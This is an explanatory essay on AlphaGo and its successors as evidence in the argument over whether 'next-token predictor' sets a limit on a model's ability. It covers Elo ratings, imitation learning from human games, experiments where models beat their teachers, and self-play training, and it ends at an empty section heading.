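# AlphaGo as a precedent: machines that outplay people while being called next-move predictors

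## The claim, the games and the terms needed to judge it

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, describes it as the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, a decade before many experts thought that possible. Its successors play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person. A main part of these programs is a policy network, a neural network that takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move. In the original AlphaGo, this network first learned to predict the next move in records of human games.

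Because of that detail, people now also cite AlphaGo in arguments about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time giving probabilities for the next piece, and people often dismiss it as "just a next-token predictor". *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, by the blogger Boris the Brave (2026), lists the conclusions they draw from this: that the models cannot do some task, that no real cognition goes on in them, and that they are only guessing. The game programs show that a system can beat every human at a task and still be truthfully described as choosing a likely next move, so that description alone does not establish a limit on a system's ability.

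*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a version of this answer. The page concedes that AlphaGo does not show that language models in particular will surpass people at science or engineering, but the example does remove one reason to think they cannot.

Others cite AlphaGo for the opposite conclusion. Thore Graepel, one of its main authors, argues that its most famous move came from searching through possible futures and that language models have no such search, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), *AlphaGo核心作者*. Both sides have some support because AlphaGo combined move prediction with search. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, describes a policy network that suggests moves, a value network that estimates who will win from a position, and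 a tree search that explores possible continuations move by move and compares where they lead before the program chooses. AlphaGo's value as an example of a move predictor that outplays people therefore depends on how much of its strength came from the search and whether the policy network could have won without it.

### Go and the matches

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move, but a player captures an opponent's stone, along with any stones connected to it, by filling every empty point next to them. Captured stones come off the board. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other by the end. White receives points to compensate for moving second, 7.5 in the match against Lee, and the half point rules out a draw. Go has no chance or hidden information, so a computer could in principle play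 it perfectly by following every line of play to its end and assuming that each player always picks the best move. Programs have solved tic-tac-toe and checkers exactly.

Go has too many possible lines of play to search them all. With about 250 choices at each turn and about 150 moves in a game, there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰. For comparison, Dean gives the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and puts the tree for Go at more than 10²⁰⁰ times the size of the tree for chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. At that rate, enumerating every line of Go would take about 10³⁵¹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

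Nobody can enumerate chess either. Deep Blue managed without, by looking six to eight moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with rules that people had written. This worked badly in Go, where the worth of a stone may depend on fights that begin dozens of moves later and where no one knew how to write down a good scoring rule. Before AlphaGo, the best programs had the strength of good amateurs, and they beat leading professionals only with a head start of four or five stones. AlphaGo's record against professionals in formal matches was as follows:

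- Fan Hui, October 2015: AlphaGo won 5–0. Fan was the European champion and a 2-dan professional (the ranks run from 1 to 9 dan). No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before.
- Lee Sedol, March 2016: AlphaGo won 4–1. Lee, a 9-dan, had two hours for each game and then three extra periods of one minute.
- Ke Jie, May 2017: a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, won 3–0 against the player then ranked first in the world.

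"Superhuman" means stronger than the best human players under stated conditions of time, handicap and opponent. The match with Ke is better evidence of superhuman play than the match with Lee, whom some rankings placed only fourth in 2016. A few months before the match with Ke, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against professionals, though nearly all were fast games, which favour a machine. AlphaGo lost one of its 74 official games, to Lee.

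### What a rating gap means

Match scores are a clumsy way of comparing a dozen versions of a program, so researchers use Elo ratings, a scale that chess players have used for decades. The gap between two ratings gives the score that one player should expect against the other. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

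with a win counting as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Suppose A stands 400 points above B. The exponent is −1, ten to that power is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Equal ratings give 50%, a gap of 200 points gives 76%, and a gap of 800 gives 99%.

DeepMind's early tests allow a rough check of the formula. DeepMind rated AlphaGo at 2,890 on one large machine and at 3,140 when spread over many machines. That 250-point gap predicts a score of 81% for the larger system, which won 77% of the games between them. The fit is decent but not exact, as one should expect from a formula that treats strength as a single number. A player who beats almost everybody may still have a weakness that a particular opponent can exploit.

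The formula uses only the differences between players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool would change no predictions, so a rating has meaning only within the group of players whose games produced it. The similarity between AlphaGo's rating of 2,890 and that of a world-class chess grandmaster is therefore meaningless. Ratings from different pools can differ even within one game. An online chess site and the international chess federation can give the same person ratings hundreds of points apart. Comparing ratings from two pools requires players who have competed in both under similar conditions.

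### Next tokens and next moves

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Next-token prediction means training a language model to give high probability to the token that comes next in its data. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* illustrates this with "The cat sat on the mat", which yields a series of exercises. Given "The", the right answer is "cat", and given "The cat", it is "sat". For each exercise, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token slightly more probable, and repeats this trillions of times.

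The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In an example from *If Anyone Builds It*, a medical report breaks off just before the result of an ammonia test, and the model gives 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal". The report continues with "normal", so the error is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If the word had been "elevated", the error would have been about 0.36. Training lowers the average error over the whole body of text. The doctor's phrasing is not enough to predict the test result, so anything that helps the model tell which patients have high ammonia will also lower the error.

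The model therefore outputs a whole set of probabilities. USC's *What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026), an exercise for students, shows this by giving a small model called TinyLlama the words "The most important thing about education is" and listing its ten most likely continuations in order. To write a sentence, the surrounding software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

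Next-move prediction has the same form as next-token prediction. The board position replaces the text so far, the legal moves replace the vocabulary, and the human player's move is the right answer. *Planning in LLMs* adds that people with purposes produced both the moves in Go records and most of the text on the internet, so a model that learns to continue either one picks up traces of those purposes.

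The two tasks can even coincide. Chess games can be written down as text, and in 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini got GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model, to play chess by giving it the game so far and letting it continue the text. It played in a recognisably human way and made human mistakes. In one game it built a strong position, then gave up a rook for an attack that looked threatening but did not work.

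Under the rules of Go, a game ends in a win or a loss, but most text has no comparable result. A program can therefore test an unusual Go move by playing on, whereas a model trained only to match existing text can be checked only against what the writer put next.

### Three senses of "next-move predictor"

Much of the quarrel comes from using one phrase for three separate properties.

In the output sense, a next-move predictor is a system that produces one move at a time. The term describes only the form of the output. A program that has never seen a human game and has learned only from winning and losing fits this definition, since it may still assign a probability to each move and then play one. A person at a Go board also fits, because they can place only one stone per turn. Machine-learning researchers use "prediction" for almost any output that a model estimates from an input, which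 is why some programmers still defend the label regardless of how the system was trained.

In the training sense, a "next-move predictor" is a system that learned by matching recorded moves. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, gives the example of a chess program that studies a large database of grandmaster games and, in a new position, plays the move a grandmaster would most likely have played. McGoldrick contrasts this program with an ideal engine that has explored every possible game and picks the move with the best chance of winning, and finds it strange to call such an engine a next-move predictor. That is right in the training sense, since the engine has no recorded move to predict. But it outputs its moves in the same form as the first program.

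The mechanism sense is that the system works internally by surface association, without look-ahead. Look-ahead here means any use of information about future moves to choose the present one, whether through explicit search or within the network itself. A lookup table is the clearest example of a system without look-ahead. Such a program could count, for every pair of consecutive moves in a database, which move most often came next, and then play that move. It would reproduce some common openings but soon go wrong, because the last two moves leave out nearly everything on the board. Old text generators worked like this. *If Anyone Builds It* describes one, built from Jane Austen's novels, that produced "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed".

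| System | Emits one move at a time | Learned by matching recorded moves | Surface association, no look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of move counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copier of grandmasters | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Player that learns only from results | Yes | No | Open |

The dispute is about the entries marked "open". People who say that a system is only a next-move predictor, and so cannot play well, usually point to its output or its training, but their conclusion requires "predictor" to describe its mechanism. Knowing that a system was trained to copy grandmasters does not tell us whether it is a huge collection of shallow associations or contains something that works out the consequences of a move. It may need to work out those consequences to guess what a grandmaster would do.

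The blogger Scott Alexander makes the general point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, with an analogy from biology. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Alexander also cites work in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside their model Claude to see how it predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it tracks its place in the line with curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating these curves. The task is strictly next-token prediction, yet the mechanism is much more than a memory of which token tends to follow which. One such case is enough to refute the inference from how a system was trained to how it works, but separate evidence is needed to show that a system looks ahead.

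It is as easy to mistake good moves for proof of look-ahead as it is to mistake imitation in training for proof of its absence. *Planning in LLMs* uses Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car in a valley must first back up the left slope to gain the speed to climb the right one. A model that has learned from an expert's driving will start by going left, which looks like foresight, but it may do so merely because the expert did.

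Being a next-move predictor, even in the mechanism sense, limits a program's strength less directly than it seems to. If someone stored the choices of McGoldrick's ideal engine in a table, with one entry for each position, the table would involve no search during a game, yet no opponent could outplay it, because all the search was done beforehand. Such a table is easy to make for tic-tac-toe but impossible for Go, where each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white. That allows about 10¹⁷² arrangements, far too many to store. A real program has to use a network of modest size to choose moves in positions it has never encountered, and how well it can do this without search has to be measured.

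The sections that follow therefore take the game programs part by part and ask which of the three senses is true of each.

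## Copying expert moves, and when a copy beats its teachers

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first policy network as a next-move predictor, using only records of human games. It trained one other part of AlphaGo this way, a small, fast predictor that the search used to play games out, but that predictor picked the human's move only 24% of the time. The policy network is therefore the better test of whether a program that copies people can outplay them.

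### From the board to a probability for each move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the network's input as a stack of 48 grids, each with one number for every point of the board. Three mark the player's own stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Eight record how many turns ago a player placed each stone. Another eight give the number of empty points next to each connected group, which shows how close the group is to capture. Two contain the results of a small search routine that plays out ladders, long chases in which one player threatens a capture on every move and the other escapes by a single step.

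The network does no search itself, but its input contains a little look-ahead. It predicts human moves nearly as well without this help. Its best accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.7% when its only input was the stones and the recent moves.

The network has 13 layers. The first 12 are convolutional in the usual sense: a layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every point of the board. At each point, a filter in the first layer multiplies the numbers in the surrounding 5 by 5 square by its weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero. The next 11 layers do the same with 3 by 3 squares of the previous layer's output. Each of them extends the reach by one line, so by the end the score of a point can depend on stones up to 13 lines away. The version that played Fan Hui had 192 filters in each layer, which works out at about 3.9 million weights. A last layer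 combines the 192 results at each point into a single score z, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a | s) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b)

Here s is the position, a is a move, and the sum runs over all the moves b.

The training data were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. Silver and colleagues give the players' ranks as 6 to 9 dan. These are amateur ranks, on a separate scale from the professional ones. DeepMind set aside a million positions for testing and used the rest in all eight rotations and reflections. Training lowered the cross-entropy loss, which is the same measure of error that language models use:

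L = −(1/m) Σ_k ln p(a_k | s_k)

where a_k is the move that the human played in position s_k and m is the number of positions in the batch. The training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

This loss trains the network to imitate players as a group rather than any particular player. Suppose that 60% of the players who reach some position choose move A and 40% choose move B. If the network gives A the probability p, its average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. A perfect copier therefore matches how often the group chooses each move, and this greatly affects how strong it can become.

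### Accuracy on human moves

On the test positions, the most accurate version of the network had the human's move as its first choice 57.0% of the time. Silver and colleagues give 44.4% as the best result from any other research group. The version DeepMind used in matches scored 55.4%. The most accurate version was larger and averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took more than ten times as long. When each network guided AlphaGo's search, the slower one won only 5% of the games between them.

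The advance was more gradual than those two numbers show. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reported the 44.4%, and *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55.2% in the same month. Maddison, Huang and their two colleagues all later worked on AlphaGo. Before 2014, the best predictors matched patterns of stones from large hand-built collections or used two-layer networks, and scored between 25% and 41%.

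Clark and Storkey had also deliberately made the task harder by withholding the previous moves from their network. They pointed to a 2008 network whose accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without that information, apparently because it had relied heavily on players' tendency to answer near the last stone. This is a clear case of surface association, which helps to predict moves but doesn't help much in choosing good ones.

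Strong players often disagree about a move, and several moves may be equally good, so a score of 57% is better than it sounds. Aja Huang, a 6-dan amateur and one of Maddison's co-authors, attempted the same task and got 52%, give or take six points. Maddison and colleagues' network ranked the move played in the game among its top ten 94% of the time. Chess predictors have levelled off at a similar accuracy. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report a record 57.1% on online games between people, up from 55.9%. One of their models scores 55.4% with a sixteenth of the parameters of the largest.

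### Accuracy and playing strength

Clark and Storkey gave two reasons why a good predictor might play badly. During a game, the network and its opponent may make moves that experts would not, and reach positions unlike any in the records. And a network that predicts the expert's move half the time may choose terrible moves the other half. In a 150-move game, where each side makes 75 moves, a player who blundered on only 2% of them would have a 78% chance of blundering at least once.

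Earlier move predictors had indeed been poor players, and several lost regularly to GNU Go, a traditional program of modest strength. The deeper networks of 2014 beat it. Clark and Storkey's won between 85% and 91% of its games, while Maddison and colleagues tested networks of several sizes:

| Network | Human moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
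| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Among these networks, a few points of accuracy made a large difference in strength. Maddison and colleagues also gave the network the rank of the player whose move it had to predict as an input, so that during play they could set it to predict the moves of a stronger or weaker person. With the same weights, the network won 49% of its games against a fixed opponent when the rank was set to 1-dan and 68% when it was set to 9-dan.

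Pachi, an open-source program that chooses moves by simulating many games to the end, was a harder opponent. Maddison and colleagues' network won 47% of its games when Pachi simulated 10,000 games per move, and 11% when it simulated 100,000. Silver and colleagues quote the 11% as the state of the art before AlphaGo. AlphaGo's own imitation-trained network, playing without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi set to 400,000 simulations.

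The two networks predicted human moves almost equally well, at 55.2% and 55.4%, despite their difference in strength. The richer input may explain part of that difference. When DeepMind cut the input from 48 grids to 20, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points, but the reduced network won 38% of its games against the full one.

The same tournament allows a rough comparison between the network and its teachers. The network alone had an Elo rating of 1,517. Crazy Stone and Zen, two commercial programs that had reached 6 dan on KGS, were rated 1,929 and 1,888. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 points, which puts the network nearly two ranks below 6 dan, the lowest rank in its training data.

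This comparison is approximate. The programs may have earned their KGS ranks with different versions from those that played in the tournament. The network won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, as the ratings predict, but it also won all of a small number of games against Zen, which the ratings don't predict. Maddison and colleagues, who report exactly the same numbers of games and positions for their own KGS data, say the players' ranks varied, with more players at the lower dan levels. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the network had become stronger than the strong amateurs it learned from. The rating formula predicts that it would win about one game in 2,700 against the complete AlphaGo, which was rated 2,890.

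### Why a copy can be better than the people it copies

Chess has clearer cases, because online servers keep the games of millions of players at every level. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues trained nine networks on games from Lichess, a free chess server. Each network learned from players near one rating, from 1100 up to 1900. The researchers wanted the networks to play like those people, but each turned out to play better than they do. Lichess lists the network trained on 1100-rated players at 1434 in fast games and 1582 in slow ones. The two ratings come from separate pools, but both are far above 1100.

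Anderson and colleagues compare playing this network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Suppose that in some position each player has a 60% chance of finding the best move and a 10% chance of playing each of four others. If five players vote independently and break ties at random, the move with the most votes is the best one about 84% of the time. With 25 voters, it is the best one more than 99% of the time. A network that has learned to predict these players' moves gives the best move a probability of 60% and each of the others 10%. If it always plays the move it rates most likely, it is right every time this position comes up, although none of the players it learned from was right more than 60% of the time. If three such positions decide a game, a single player finds the best move in all three only 22% of the time.

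The best move can be the most common choice even when most players miss it. If 20% of players find it and the other 80% split evenly among 16 other moves, each of those moves gets only 5%.

The step from the crowd's habits to the most common move is separate from the training. A program can draw its moves at the frequencies it has learned, or it can favour the likelier ones. The usual control is a number called the temperature, τ, which changes each probability p_i to

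p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the best move in the first example rises from 60% to 90%, and the mistakes fall to 2.5% each. As τ approaches zero, the program plays its most likely move every time.

### The transcendence experiments

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for a model that outperforms every expert who produced its data. They tested the idea by training 50-million-parameter language models on Lichess games from 2023. The models received the moves so far as a string of characters, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules, and learned to predict the next character. Each model learned only from games of players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

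To measure strength, the researchers had each network play 300 games against weakened levels of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. A network lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. At higher temperatures, their advantage over the teachers disappeared. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap at any temperature.

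The networks' ratings are indirect. The networks played Stockfish, whose levels the researchers had rated through games against three of the Maia bots, and those bots had earned their own ratings on Lichess. This method could easily shift a result by some tens of points, but it could hardly account for the first network's margin of 450 points or more over the best players in its data.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they assume, low temperature is necessary. Let k players contribute equally to the records of every position. A perfect copier then gives each move the average of the players' probabilities. Score every move with a reward, such as the chance of winning after it, and write R(f) for the average reward of a player f. Because this reward is linear in the probabilities, the copier f̂ gets

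R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

A copier that draws moves at their learned frequencies cannot beat its best teacher, because its expected result is an average of its teachers' results, and an average is never larger than the largest number in it. A copier that always plays its most likely move can, because the most common move of a crowd can be better than the average move of any member. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, one expert plays the right move 45% of the time and a particular mistake 55% of the time. Another also plays the right move 45% of the time but makes a different mistake, so each expert's most frequent move is wrong. In the average of the two, the right move has 45% and each mistake has 27.5%, so the copier's most likely move is right.

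The gain in real games came mostly from a few positions. The researchers took 100 games between the network capped at 1000 and Stockfish's lowest level, and compared the network's moves with moves drawn from the same network at τ = 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably for most of the game and then blunder, with different players making different blunders.

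Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found that the variation shrank as the rating cap rose, as their explanation requires. However, the measurement only covers positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games, so it leaves out most of the middle game, where almost every position is new.

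Three networks are also weak evidence about what causes the effect. A small network that plays without a board may be close to its limit at a rating of 1500, whoever its teachers are. Training a larger network on games with the same rating cap would help separate the two explanations. Results from an artificial task did support the role of diversity. Five simulated experts labelled points using noisy versions of a known rule, and a simple model beat the best expert when the experts' errors differed widely and the temperature was low.

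### Errors that the teachers share

The voting argument holds only when the players' errors are scattered. If 60% of the players make the same tempting mistake and 40% find the right move, a copier that draws moves at their learned frequencies is right 40% of the time, like its teachers. At low temperature, which removes scattered errors, it makes this shared mistake every time. More games from the same players would not help, because they would only reinforce the mistake.

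The Maia networks predict human chess moves, including mistakes. In one position that Anderson and colleagues describe, a natural-looking pawn move is wrong, and the networks predict that players make this mistake until they reach a rating of around 1500. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Many human errors are therefore regular enough for a network to learn along with the good moves.

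The same reasoning offers one explanation for why AlphaGo's first network was only modestly strong. Experts make fewer careless errors than beginners, so averaging their moves removes less, and what remains may include habits and opinions shared by a whole generation of players. The other likely explanation is that the network copied the experts imperfectly. Zhang and colleagues' proofs assume unlimited data and a learner that can match any pattern. But Maddison and colleagues found that their network did almost as badly on positions it had trained on as on new ones, which suggests that it was still too small or too briefly trained to absorb everything in the records. Such a network adds errors of its own, which averaging across experts does not remove.

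### Other ways to combine teachers

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to get more out of a group than its best member can offer. The first is majority voting, which the paper calls skill denoising, and the other two are skill selection and skill generalization. The paper tests all three on a made-up world of facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with partly false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world, and language models learned from the paragraphs. In the denoising test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

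Skill selection covers the case where experts contribute most in the areas they know best, as when people play familiar openings or write about their own subjects. The proof about averages leaves this case out because it assumes that every expert contributes equally everywhere. Suppose Ann finds the right move 80% of the time in one opening and 40% in another, while Ben has the opposite strengths. Each averages 60% over the two openings. If Ann played nine tenths of the recorded games in her good opening and Ben nine tenths in his, a copier that draws moves at their recorded frequencies is right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of the time in each, which beats both players' averages without a lower temperature.

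For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this kind of improvement requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's reward on a question, g is that expert's share of the data on it, and E is the average over the questions in the test. In words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who supplies more of the data on it. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for both openings. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and that they wrote mainly about what they knew. This helps with shared misconceptions, as long as the people who hold them write less on the subject than those who know better. If an error is common among the experts themselves, selection does not remove it.

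In skill generalization, the model answers a question that no single expert could. One expert might know who directed a film and another where that director was born, and the question asks for the birthplace of the film's director. The results here were much weaker. A model trained on 80,000 two-step questions, each within one expert's knowledge, correctly answered 34% of the questions that required knowledge from more than one expert. Guessing the most common answer of the right type gets 20%. More varied wording raised the model's score to 37%. The score passed 60% when the model first wrote down the intermediate name, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

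### How far copying goes

These experiments don't show how strong a program can become by learning from human games alone. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess program that learned only from human games and played at grandmaster level against opponents rated about 2500. But Allie used search to reach this level and matched its opponents' skill less well without it, so its grandmaster strength isn't evidence of what copying alone can do. Chess networks that play very strongly without search have usually learned from engines rather than people.

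Low temperature also limits the kind of move a copier can play. Zhang and colleagues say their effect removes errors, and do not offer it as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Abreu and colleagues likewise leave the discovery of new skills outside their taxonomy. A copier may still play well in a position nobody has recorded, if what it learned elsewhere carries over. But it has learned to rank moves by how often people would play them. If one strong player in a hundred would find a brilliant move, a perfect copier gives it a 1% probability, and at low temperature almost never plays it.

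## Self-play: from predicting people to predicting what wins

A program can learn how good a move is, even one that people rarely choose, by playing it and seeing who wins. In 2016 DeepMind took a network trained to copy human players and adjusted it based on the results of games against its own earlier versions. In 2017 the company trained a network without any human games. Both networks still output a probability for each possible move, but their training no longer aimed to match human choices.

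### Adjusting the copy by wins and losses

DeepMind's second policy network had the same layers as the imitation-trained one and started with a copy of its weights. In each training game, the current version played an opponent drawn at random from a pool of earlier versions. DeepMind added the latest version to the pool after every 500 rounds of training. Silver and colleagues used a pool because a network that plays only its current self may learn tricks that work only against that opponent.

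The training method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and looks much like imitation when written down. While the first network was learning from human games, each recorded move a in a position s changed its weights σ by

Δσ ∝ ∂ ln p_σ(a | s) / ∂σ

The right-hand side is the direction in which the weights must move to make a more probable. In self-play, the new network's weights ρ change by

Δρ ∝ z_t · ∂ ln p_ρ(a_t | s_t) / ∂ρ

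Here a_t is the move played at turn t, and z_t is +1 if the player who made it won the game and −1 if that player lost. The move now comes from the program instead of a person, and the change is multiplied by z_t. After each game, training makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable.

This is a crude way to assign credit, because winners also make bad moves and losers make good ones. The method relies on playing many games. A good move turns up in more wins than losses, so the changes in its favour eventually outweigh the changes against it.

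Take a copied network that plays move A 60% of the time and move B 40% of the time, as the people in its records did. Suppose that in self-play A leads to a win half the time and B leads to a win 70% of the time. With wins counted as +1 and losses as −1, the average result is 0 after A and 0.4 after B. The average push on each move's score, the number that the network turns into a probability, is then proportional to

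p_A × p_B × (0.4 − 0) = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096

upwards for B and downwards for A. The push continues until the network plays B almost every time. The popularity of A among people affects only where this process starts.

Silver and colleagues also made the changes less noisy by subtracting the position's expected result, v(s_t), from z_t, so that the multiplier became z_t − v(s_t). If a player has a 90% chance of winning, the expected result is 0.8, so a win counts for 0.2 and a loss for −1.8. This refinement gave a small improvement.

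Training took one day on 50 graphics processors and used 1.28 million games, in 10,000 batches of 128. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation-trained network it started from. By the rating formula, a score of 80% corresponds to a gap of about 240 points, roughly one amateur rank. Without any search, the new network also won 85% of its games against Pachi set to 100,000 simulations per move.

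Self-play accounts for only part of the rise from the 11% that Maddison and colleagues' network scored at that setting, since AlphaGo's imitation-trained network was already much stronger than theirs. The head-to-head score is a better measure of what self-play added, but it is also hard to interpret. The new network drew its moves at random according to its probabilities. If its opponent did the same, some of the margin may have come from sharper probabilities rather than better first choices. Sharper probabilities cut out occasional blunders, just as a low temperature does.

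### A network that predicts the winner

The value network has almost the same design as the policy network, but its output is a single number between −1 and +1. DeepMind trained it to estimate

v(s) ≈ E[z | position s, with p_ρ choosing the moves for both sides]

which is the average result if two copies of the reinforcement-trained network play on from position s. Training reduced the squared error (z − v(s))², where z is the actual result of a game that passed through s.

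DeepMind first tried to train this network on complete games from the KGS records, but it memorised their results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The records contain about 180 positions per game, all labelled with that game's result, and consecutive positions differ by only one stone. The network could therefore lower its error by recognising a game and recalling who won, which doesn't help it predict the result of a new game.

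To remedy this, DeepMind played a separate game for each of more than 30 million positions. The program picked a turn number U at random between 1 and 450. The imitation-trained network played the first U − 1 moves, the program made one legal move at random, and the reinforcement-trained network then played both sides to the end. DeepMind kept only the position just after the random move and the final result. The earlier moves made the positions varied, including some that no sensible player would reach. Because the stronger network made all the later moves, the result was a fair sample of the quantity the value network had to estimate.

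After a week of training on this data, the network had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it had memorised very little. Its evaluations of positions from human games were nearly as accurate as those from playing each position out many times with the reinforcement-trained network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

Self-play contributed to the finished program mostly through the value network. The version that beat Fan Hui still used the policy network trained to predict human moves as the prior in its search, because it played better with that network than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move, which gives the search less to choose from.

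### AlphaGo Zero and the prediction of its own search

For the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games played by the full AlphaGo program, including its search, and repeated the process several times. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues extended this idea to the policy network in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games.

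AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For a position s and weights θ,

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where p contains a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, and v estimates the result. The input contains the stones now on the board, the stones at the seven previous turns and the colour to play. DeepMind removed the liberty counts, the ladder results and the other prepared features of the 2016 network. The program still had the rules of Go, a network shaped to fit the grid, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its worth.

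The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats these steps:

1. In each position, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. The number of times the search tried each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. The program draws its move from π.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the winner. The program stores every position s with its search probabilities π and the result z, counted as +1 if the player to move in s won and −1 if that player lost.
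4. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z. The improved network guides the search in later games.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a ln p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's. The third, with c = 0.0001, is a small penalty on large weights to discourage memorising.

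Suppose the network gives three moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and v = 0.2, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. The search uses 320 of its simulations on A, 1,200 on B and 80 on C, because B kept leading to good positions. The target π is therefore 20%, 75% and 5%. The cross-entropy is

−(0.20 ln 0.50 + 0.75 ln 0.30 + 0.05 ln 0.20) ≈ 1.12

It would fall to its minimum, about 0.69, if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If the player then loses the game, the value term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers v for positions like this one.

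The cross-entropy term is the imitation loss with a different target. If π gives 100% to the move that a person played, the term becomes the loss that DeepMind used on human records. AlphaGo Zero is therefore an unusual kind of "next-move predictor". It learns to match recorded moves, but the records are of its own searches. According to the paper, DeepMind trains the network to predict AlphaGo's move selections and the winners of its games.

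In self-play, the network learns to predict the search's move probabilities, which usually select much stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities do. Training on its own raw choices would teach it nothing new. Learning from the search moves some of the search's strength into the network, which can then immediately give an answer that previously took 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from this better answer and improves on it again. The training target therefore improves along with the network, unlike a fixed record of human games.

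This loop can get stuck if the program stops trying moves that it rates poorly. To give any legal move a chance of being tried, DeepMind mixed random noise into the prior at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program drew its moves from π at a temperature of 1. After that, it almost always played the move the search had tried most. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it had to win more than 55% of them to take over generating the training games.

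### Training time and results

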